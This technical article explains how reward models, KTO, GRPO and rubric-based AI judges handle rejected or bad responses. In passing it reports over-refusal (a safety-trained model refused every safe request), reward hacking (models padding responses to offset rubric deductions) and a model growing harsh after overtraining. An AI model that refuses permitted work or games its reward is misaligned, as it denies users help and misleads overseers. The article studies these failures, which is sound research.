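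A negative score means that a response ranks below any response to the same prompt with a positive score, not that it is bad. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to +16.6. Different training methods may explain some of that range, but two versions of the same developer's model, built on the same base, averaged −30.4 and −9.3.

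Nor does a negative score necessarily make a response less likely once reinforcement learning begins. With the KL penalty described earlier, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × exp(r / β)

Adding c(x) to every response's score multiplies every response's term by exp(c(x)/β). Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels this factor, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) also note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Scores of −7 and −8 therefore give two responses the same relative probabilities as scores of 2 and 1.

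### Comparing scores across prompts

Comparisons can give good estimates of relative scores if each item is compared with many others. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry formula. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, had compared 130 models in 1.7 million votes, or more than 26,000 comparisons per model on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison.

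If the model stored each score separately, such data would determine only the difference between the two scores in each pair. Both scores could shift by the same amount, independently of every other pair, even one for the same prompt. But the network computes every score from text with the same parameters, so a response that resembles losing responses elsewhere tends to get a low score too. Any meaning that scores have across prompts comes from this generalisation.

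Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much reward model scores vary from prompt to prompt. On one dataset, HelpSteer2, human ratings showed almost no overall difference between prompts. Yet in six reward models, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores. Much of the variation in scores on that dataset therefore depends on which prompt a response answers.

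In an older dataset, HelpSteer, some prompts did have better responses than others. The researchers used each model's scores to select the best 30% of 1,512 responses. The selected responses had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which keeps the ranking within every prompt the same. Selecting by the adjusted scores lowered the average rating for all six models. The drops were 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points for the three models trained only on pairs. Training on pairs does not determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, but in these models the constants still contained useful information.

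A fixed score cut-off is a fragile basis for calling a response bad. A cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. HelpSteer2 may contain better responses, but nobody can tell that from the scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the same problem with thresholds and adds labels of good, normal and bad to the training.

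Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts, because two such responses usually differ more in quality than two responses to one prompt, which should make annotators' choices more reliable. The constants c(x) would also no longer cancel, so the data would give some information about them. But annotators would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a good answer about taxes, and it isn't obvious what that choice would measure.

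### What losing responses have in common

One losing response provides little information, but many can reveal a pattern. With the weighted-sum score, each comparison lowers the weights of features that are stronger in the loser and raises the weights of those stronger in the winner, in proportion to the difference between the two representations. Over thousands of pairs, the changes from features that differ at random mostly cancel out. Features that are repeatedly stronger in the losers accumulate a penalty, whether or not they caused the rejections.

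An annotator who rejects a hateful paragraph about gay people objects to the hatred, but the label applies to the whole paragraph. Christian and colleagues found traces of this in the tokens that reward models scored lowest. One model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. Another model from the same developer gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of code, but it scored "homosexuals" second-lowest of its roughly 128,000 tokens. The researchers think the likely cause is that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples.

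Most of the models also distinguished more finely between pleasant words than between unpleasant ones. The pattern tended to reverse when the question was about the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking annotators only which response is better, never which is worse, may leave reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses, where safety training requires precision.

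Format and length work the same way. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training set. When only one response used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, so the response without a list lost in about two cases out of three. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These cues predict the winner in the training data, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) stresses about surface cues in general, so a reward model lowers its loss by using them.

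Models don't always learn to use the cues in their training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten surface cues in a dataset for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Editing the cues out of examples confirmed that one language model relied on nine of them and another on only six. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a similar test on preference models, rewriting responses to add a single feature, such as padding or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. On average, the added features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models' strong preference for lists mostly matched people's, but on jargon and vagueness, which the models also favored, they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

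A reward model may learn little from a losing response whose mistake is subtle. Xie and colleagues show that the size of an update depends on how wrong the model is and on how far apart its representations of the two responses are. A refusal and a harmful answer are far apart, so comparing them changes the model a lot. Two programs that differ by one faulty line are close together, so comparing them has little effect even if the model ranks them the wrong way round. On a standard benchmark, reasoning pairs produced the weakest updates. When the researchers rescaled the updates to remove the effect of distance, accuracy on those pairs rose by more than 5% in some settings. Without such a correction, a reward model can learn to penalize missing bullet points faster than it learns to penalize errors.

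Developers can choose the losing responses more carefully. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected response had been artificially padded, made vague or otherwise biased, the reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases. Penalising a feature directly is riskier. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for length while training a small model against a reward model. The answers became shorter, but they also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions, and neither of these side effects appeared without the penalty. The reward model still gave points to other features that went along with length, and training reinforced them.

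### When one score can't fit the choices

There may also be no set of scores that matches the annotators' preferences. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

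*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test of whether any set of scores can fit the choices. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between two responses' scores equals their log-odds, which is the logarithm of the first response's share of the votes divided by the second's. Around any loop of responses, the score differences must add up to zero, since (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. Scores that fit the choices exactly therefore exist if and only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero. In the example, each step has log-odds of log 2, or 0.69, and the loop adds up to 2.08, so no scores fit exactly.

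A loop can fail the test even when annotators agree about what is good. Xing attributes this to limited attention, since people notice some differences easily and miss others. Suppose the true values of responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. B and C have the same layout, so C's flaw is easy to see beside B, but A is written so differently that it is hard to compare with either.

| Pair | True difference | Share choosing the better response |
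|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% |

The majority picks the better response in every pair. But if annotators see the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0, which ranks the second-best response first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) helps explain this by proving that the formula ranks responses as the Borda count does, by their total share of votes against all rivals. A gets 60% against both B and C, a total of 1.20. B loses narrowly to A with 40% but easily beats C with 88%, a total of 1.28.

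More votes on the same pairs would produce the same wrong ranking, but a different mix of pairs could change it. If annotators rarely compared B with C, A would come first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit the formula, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses were sampled for comparison. A losing response's score can then depend partly on which responses it was compared with.

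Limited attention also makes close votes ambiguous. A 50–50 split may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few annotators noticed. The Bradley–Terry model assigns both cases a score gap of zero. Xing shows that halving annotators' attention to a small difference roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which response is better. If annotators ignore the difference entirely, no number of votes is enough. A fluent answer with a hidden error can therefore avoid the penalty that a clumsy but harmless one receives.

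It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Xing tested 15,001 votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena. Loops that no scores could represent made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, when chance alone would produce about 2.5%. The excess is statistically significant but small, so one score per model is a good approximation for this kind of data, though it is sometimes wrong. The votes pooled many people and prompts, which can create loops without any lapse of attention. They also ranked whole models, and single responses to one prompt may behave differently.

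Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is true when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several responses, but in reinforcement learning the size of the gap between scores also matters. A gap of 1 means that 27% of annotators would have preferred the losing response. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by exp(10), or about 22,000, in the optimal policy.

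## Can training tell a bad response from one that is only worse than another?

Adding the same constant to every Bradley–Terry score doesn't change the loss, so a reward model trained only on pairs has no score that separates good responses from bad ones. Developers can add such a dividing point, or zero, in several ways, but its meaning depends on the method, and reinforcement learning can remove it before it affects the language model.

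### Predicting the thumbs-down

The most direct way is to train on single responses, as Nie and colleagues did in their thumbs-down model for Meta's AI characters. This classifier reads the conversation and the response and computes a number u, and σ(u) is the predicted chance that the user presses the button. With s = 1 if the user pressed it and s = 0 if not, the loss is

L = −[s log σ(u) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u))]

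The derivative of the loss with respect to u is σ(u) − s, which doesn't depend on a second response. Adding a constant to every u changes the loss, so training determines the zero point of u, where the predicted chance of a thumbs-down is 50%.

A u of zero means a message has a 50% chance of a thumbs-down, which doesn't establish whether the message is good or bad. BlenderBot's users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of messages, so a classifier with no other information would give every message a u of about −3.8. A message with a u of −1 would have a 27% chance of a thumbs-down, 12 times the average, but its score would still be on the "good" side of zero. A developer who wants to find bad responses has to set the cut-off some other way, such as by checking against careful human labels.

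Researchers call a reward model pointwise if it scores one response at a time, and pairwise if it reads two responses and picks the better one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, defines these terms by the model's output, so they don't indicate how the model was trained. Nie and colleagues' main reward model was pointwise, but they trained it on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so its scores had no fixed zero point. This caused trouble when they tried to find difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores. Longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality, and role-play and romantic prompts were overrepresented by a factor of four.

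Some reward models learn from several grades of feedback. *WildReward* (2026) uses four ordered levels of user reaction, with positive engagement ranked above a user's correction of an error. The model predicts the probability of each level, and its score is the probability-weighted average of the levels, from 1 to 4. A low score therefore means that the model predicts a low-ranked user reaction. Training uses only the order of the levels, but the averaging treats the steps between them as equal.

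*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* divides a rating scale into regions for bad, normal and good responses, and trains a reward model to put its probability in the region that matches a response's label. Across four model sizes, this changed average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points. A small effect isn't surprising, because benchmarks that mainly test which response is better barely measure whether a model can separate good responses from bad ones.

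### The cost model of Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined comparisons with labels for single responses. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Both responses in a pair could be safe, or both unsafe.

The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Let C₁ be the cost of the more harmful response in a pair and C₂ the cost of the other. Let s be +1 for a response that crowdworkers marked harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The loss for the pair is

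L = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two are small when harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs. If both responses in a pair are harmless, those two terms are small when both costs are negative.

| Costs of the two responses | Comparison term | Sign terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
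| 3 and 1 | 0.13 | 4.36 | 4.49 |

The gap is 2 in both rows, so the comparison term is the same for both. The sign terms penalize the second row much more, because its scores place two harmless responses on the harmful side.

Dai and colleagues interpret the zero as an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. Marking a response as harmful then adds one more comparison, which ranks it as more harmful than the imaginary one. In the first round of training, the cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero and ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly. For a later model that covered all three rounds, the figures were 85.8% and 70.4%.

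Reinforcement learning needs the zero to determine when the model is safe enough. The policy is trained to maximize reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit. A multiplier sets how much the cost counts, and it rises when the average is over the limit and falls when it is under. After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's responses harmful, compared with 53.08% for the model it started from. However, because the limit applies to the average, many very safe responses can offset a few harmful ones.

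The comparisons also mattered. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, training improved harmlessness much less. A yes-or-no label can't show which of two harmful responses is closer to acceptable, and training needs that information to improve a model that still produces mostly harmful responses.

Later work, such as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), still counts a response as harmful if its cost is above zero. But *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparison forces the model to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost. This isn't a problem by itself, since both costs can stay below zero, as in the first row of the table. The paper also shows two safe responses that Safe RLHF's cost model scored at 0.80 and 0.70, and so classified as unsafe. The paper's own model, trained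 on safety labels, classified both as safe, but two examples aren't enough to show how often Safe RLHF's model makes this mistake.

### Ties and "both are bad"

Annotators can also reject both responses in a comparison, if the form lets them. Chatbot Arena has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. An ordinary tie provides less information than the last of these. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses a formula named after the statisticians Rao and Kupper, in which a response wins with probability

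P(win) = σ(d − α)

A preference model can allow for ties by giving each response a probability σ(d − α) of winning and leaving the remaining probability for a tie. σ is the logistic function, d is the response's score minus the other's, and a larger α makes ties more common. If α is log 3, two responses with equal scores each win 25% of the time and tie 50% of the time. With a gap of 3, the better one wins 87% of the time and they tie 11% of the time. Training on a tie therefore narrows the gap between the two scores. It doesn't affect where the pair sits on the scale, so a tie between two excellent poems has the same effect as a tie between two terrible ones.

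Developers often drop ties or don't allow them, which makes the remaining preferences look stronger than they are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that when two models on Chatbot Arena were almost equally good, the median share of ties was 21.1%. If annotators must choose between two equally good responses, one goes into the dataset as the loser. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a reward model trained on such forced choices misjudges how much better one response is than another.

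A vote for "both are bad" does carry information about the zero. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model to predict how Arena's models would score on a given prompt. They imagined an extra model that is always bad and fixed its score at zero. If the two real models have scores a and b, then

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

Two models that both score 0 get this verdict a third of the time. The chance drops to 6% if both score 2 and rises to 79% if both score −2. The Bradley–Terry formula would treat all three pairs alike because the gap between the scores is zero in each. The scores belong to whole models, but the same formula could apply to single responses.

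What counts as bad depends on the annotators' instructions. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) could choose "Neither response is valid", but only for egregious problems, such as when neither response followed the prompt's instructions or gave a correct answer. If both merely had room for improvement, the annotators had to pick a winner. So if a losing response in that dataset has a fatal flaw, the winner shouldn't have one. In a dataset without the option, both responses may be useless.

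People's standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing fixed model versions. In their account, a voter presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below the voter's threshold. For the same pair of models, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. In 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

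The change wasn't just due to new voters, since the same voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. As far as Chen and colleagues could measure, the prompts and the site's interface didn't explain it either. They think people's expectations rose as newer models improved. If so, a developer who pools "bad" labels from different years mixes different standards, and the same answer could pass one year and fail the next. This affects comparisons less. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how harsh voters were each month, and correcting for this cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do something similar by asking annotators to judge the same set of old responses every few months.

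### KTO

KTO trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, and uses a zero point for scoring responses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced the method in *KTO* (2024) and named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and that losses weigh more than gains.

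KTO starts from a response's implied reward, which measures how far training has changed its probability:

r = log(probability under the policy) − log(probability under the reference model)

The loss for one response depends on its label.

Desirable: L = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

Undesirable: L = λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The loss for a desirable response falls as r rises above the reference point z₀, and the loss for an undesirable one falls as r drops below it. The constant β controls how quickly the loss levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, respectively.

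In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, or the average r of the policy's own responses. It is zero at the start of training and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that z₀ is meant to make the model learn what specifically makes a response desirable. If the model raises the response's reward through a blunt change that also raises the KL divergence, it makes no progress.

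Generating new responses to measure z₀ would be slow, so KTO estimates it from mismatched pairs in the training batch. It pairs each prompt with the next prompt's response, and the last prompt with the first response, so the question about Australia's capital might be paired with a pasta recipe. KTO calculates the implied reward of each mismatched pair and takes the average, or zero if the average is negative. The correct pairs would give a less typical figure, because people often picked those responses for being especially good or bad. The estimate is biased but quick to compute. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and by 3.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

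Despite its name, the reference point doesn't decide whether a response is good or bad. The label does that, and KTO always pushes an undesirable response down, even if r is already below z₀. The reference point affects only how hard it pushes. For an undesirable response, the weight on the push is

λ_U × β × σ(β(r − z₀)) × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

With β at 0.1, z₀ at 0 and λ_U at 1, the weight changes as follows.

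| Implied reward of the undesirable response | Weight on the push down |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0007 |
| 0 | 0.0250 |
| −10 | 0.0197 |
| −20 | 0.0105 |
| −50 | 0.0007 |

By the time the implied reward has fallen to −50, KTO's push against the response is about 38 times weaker than at the start. A fall that size divides the probability of the whole response by about 5 × 10²¹, but in a response of 100 tokens, it takes an average fall of only about 39% in each token's probability. The push never reaches zero, but other examples soon have more influence on training.

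KTO also barely corrects an undesirable response when the policy has made it much more likely than the reference model did. A reward model's loss on pairs, by contrast, pushes hardest when the model is most wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's weak correction as an advantage, because an example that conflicts so strongly with everything else the model has learned may have the wrong label. KTO can also ignore examples that are correct but difficult, so they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk.

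The two weights help when one label is much more common than the other, as in most user feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing good ones.

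### What the KTO experiments showed

In the 2024 experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO instead of DPO on the same preference data raised its GSM8K score from 40.0% to 53.5%. KTO still reached 50.0% with half the data, using only one response from each pair. In a separate test, people preferred the KTO model's responses to those in the dataset 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model's.

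In one KTO run, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples and kept all the undesirable ones. The resulting model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full pairs. They gave each remaining desirable example a weight of 13.33, so together these examples still counted for a third more than all the undesirable ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the model learned mostly from rejections. It shows that KTO needs few good examples, and that most rejected responses don't need to be paired with a preferred one.

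None of this shows that KTO benefits from knowing which responses are bad. KTO can learn from absolute judgements, but most of its training data in these tests came from ordinary preference pairs, which only record which of two responses was preferred. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, which they call a "naive assumption".

A later study gives an idea of how wrong the assumption can be. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge compare the responses in a popular KTO dataset with those of LLaDA, the model they were about to train. The responses labelled undesirable won 47.3% of the time, with ties split equally, and the desirable ones won 70.1%. By that measure, the average "undesirable" response was almost as good as what the model already wrote.

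LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several steps instead of writing one token after another. Its exact probabilities are impractical to compute, so Jindal and colleagues used an approximation and replaced z₀ with the average implied reward of the batch. Using this average as the baseline, rather than no baseline, raised the trained model's win rate over the original by 5 to 9 points. They also found that removing desirable examples did much more harm than removing undesirable ones, even after adjusting the weights.

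Another extension identifies which part of a response is bad. If a program has three correct functions and one faulty one, it fails its tests, and ordinary KTO makes all four less likely. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, tested each function separately by placing it in a program where everything else was known to work. They then added a KTO loss for each function to the one for the whole program. On two difficult coding benchmarks, this improved on ordinary KTO by 8% to 12% for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. These gains are relative. The smaller model had solved only about 5% of the problems on either benchmark before training, so its gain over ordinary KTO was less than one percentage point.

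The separate tests also caught mistakes in programs that had passed. One training set had 1,194 functions or programs with this kind of conflict, and keeping them made the function labels more useful. When a language model replaced the tests, it marked too many functions as failing, and training on its labels gave worse results.

### How reinforcement learning moves the zero

Even if a reward model has a sensible zero, training may not use it. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline from each reward to get the advantage, then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

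Subtracting a baseline, a typical reward, from each reward makes training less noisy. If every reward were positive, training without a baseline would push up every response the model sampled, even the worst, and would need many samples to favor the better ones. The baseline doesn't change the average direction of training, because pushing every possible response up equally would leave their probabilities unchanged.

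GRPO gets its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Groups of eight are a common example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses that size to illustrate a large training run in which the reward model scores about 400 million responses. Suppose an automatic check gives each correct answer a 1 and each failure a 0.

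| Failures out of eight | Advantage of each failure | Advantage of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

With one failure, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the failure gets (0 − 0.875) / 0.33, or −2.65. Training therefore pushes the same wrong answer down seven times as hard when it is the only failure as when it is one of seven.

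If all eight answers fail, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model would learn nothing from eight answers of "Sydney", although the checker rejected all of them. KTO would lower the probability of all eight, since each has its own label. PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, falls between the two. It trains a separate part of the network to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline. If the prediction is too high, all eight failures get negative advantages, but these shrink toward zero as the network learns to predict failure.

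Subtracting the group average also removes any zero point the reward model had. Suppose a score above 0 is acceptable, and seven responses score 5 while one scores 4. The 4 gets an advantage of −2.65, so training makes that response less likely even though it is acceptable. If seven responses score −5 and one scores −4, the −4 gets +2.65, and training makes that response more likely even though it is bad. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gap, so a 4.9 among seven 5s would get −2.65 too. If seven responses just say "Canberra" and the eighth adds four paragraphs of history, the eighth can be pushed down as hard as if it had said "Sydney".

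Safe RLHF avoids part of this problem because its multiplier responds to the average cost before any baseline is subtracted. The model can't meet the limit just by producing responses that are less harmful than its others.

Developers can also choose prompts with the baseline in mind. After their trouble with low average scores, Nie and colleagues chose prompts whose responses varied most in score. They treat a wide spread as a sign of difficulty, and it also gives training better and worse responses to compare. But when every response to a prompt is equally bad, the scores have no spread, so this method skips some of the prompts where the model most needs to improve.

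## How do AI judges turn written rules into rejections?

Developers can also write a rule and have an AI judge apply it to each response. Training a model on the judge's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Developers can change a rule by editing its text, without a new round of human labelling. But the model being trained usually doesn't receive the rule, only a number or choice that the judge derived from it.

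### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic model to be harmless without human labels of harmful responses. They wrote a list of principles, which they called a constitution, and used it in two stages.

In the first stage, Bai and colleagues start with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. They then tell the model to identify what is harmful or illegal in its response, and it writes in its critique that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. Next they ask it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the revision advises against hacking. They made four revisions for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and then trained a model to imitate the revisions.

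In this training, the model learns to imitate a better response, and the rejected response and the critique serve only to produce it. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, leaving them out made little difference to how harmless the revisions were.

In the second stage, the new model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A judge reads the conversation, the responses labelled A and B, and a principle drawn at random. Under one principle, the judge should pick the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers take the probabilities the judge assigns to the answers "A" and "B" and rescale them to sum to one. If A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.15, the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

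A soft label like this limits how far training pushes the rejected response's score below the other's. If q is the label for A, the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to A's score is σ(r_A − r_B) − q. The gap stops growing at log(q / (1 − q)), which is 1.10 for a label of 0.75. A human annotator's choice amounts to a label of 1, for which a wider gap always lowers the loss.

Using the judge's probabilities as soft labels gave much better results than labels of 0 and 1. But when the judge reasoned step by step before answering, it usually named a winner in its reasoning, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted them to between 40% and 60%, which limits the implied gap between the two responses' scores to 0.41. Without this restriction, the trained model learned to give more extreme responses.

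The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of the judge's comparisons and 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons, then used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. It was also almost never evasive. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that".

With too much training, however, the model became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", though no principle required either. A judge that picks the less harmful of two responses may keep favouring the sterner one, however stern both already are. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses, and this seemed to help. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* presents such adjustments as an advantage of written principles over values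 left implicit in human feedback.

### Checking for violations

A judge can also decide whether a single response breaks a rule. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes such a judge for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 23 rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Human raters each received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and reported whether it had. The researchers used these reports to train a rule model to estimate the probability that a conversation broke a given rule.

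Sparrow's reward added a preference score to the average of its scores on all the rules. Averaging across 23 rules weakens the penalty for breaking any one of them, since even a violation scored as certain lowers the average by only about 0.04, before the rescaling that Glaese and colleagues applied. After training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training didn't help with several rules, including those against insults and medical advice. The team had collected less data for these rules, out of concern for the raters' well-being.

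At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, needed far fewer human labels. They divided a policy on refusals into yes-or-no statements, for example that a response contains a short apology, or that it criticizes the user's values. A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and the reward is

total reward = reward model's score + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

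The researchers fitted the weights wᵢ so that, when the model should refuse a request, a polite refusal scores higher than a judgmental one, and both score higher than a response with forbidden content. When the request is safe, any refusal lowers the score. Human evaluators compared the resulting model with two others.

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
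|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Added human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Added rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The human labels came from annotators with detailed written instructions, but the first model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons for safe requests, only a third of which contained a refusal as a bad example. In the data as a whole, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. These safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to cause the over-refusal. The team had to add refusals as bad examples by hand to get the model in the table.

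The annotators' instructions distinguished safe from unsafe requests, but the pairs contained too few refusals labeled as the worse response to teach the reward model the difference. A rule applied during reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it penalizes a wrongful refusal whenever the model produces one.

### Scoring a response with a rubric

More recent methods often give each prompt its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the calculated full correction is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150.

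Suppose answer A does the calculation, uses the patient's data and says that such severe acidosis needs caution, but then recommends all 780 units. Answer B recommends 150 units and explains why a partial correction is safer, but shows no calculation and leaves out the patient's data.

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | True of A? | True of B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | Yes | No |
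| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps, then the reduced dose | 3 | No | No |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 2 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 3 | Yes | No |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | Yes | No |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for scoring responses with rubrics that have negative weights. A response's score is the total weight of the positive criteria it meets plus the total absolute weight of the negative criteria it avoids, divided by the total absolute weight of all the criteria, here 23.

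Score of A = (5 + 2 + 3 + 0) / 23 = 0.43

Score of B = (5 + 4 + 1) / 23 = 0.43

The answer with five times the recommended dose ties with the safe one. In their training runs with weighted sums, Gunjal and colleagues used different weights: 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for "pitfalls" (negative criteria). With these weights, A scores 0.38 and B 0.49. But if a lenient judge credits A with the fourth criterion for showing the steps, even though the reduced dose is missing, A rises to 0.51 and beats B.

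Deducting points for a fault has the same effect in GRPO as awarding the same number for avoiding it. If the fault is worth |w| points, and g is 1 when it is present and 0 when it isn't, a response earns |w|(1 − g) for avoiding it, which equals |w| − |w|g. The first term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. *MetaRubric* (2026) subtracts a similar constant so that a response that only avoids faults scores zero. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the advantages.

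Whether a response can make up for a fault elsewhere matters more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can offset a deduction by adding more content. Its rubrics group related criteria, and each group has a failure clause that cancels all of the group's credit if, for example, the response would delay urgent care. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for all the positive criteria. Under that rule, answer A would score zero for failing to warn about overcorrection.

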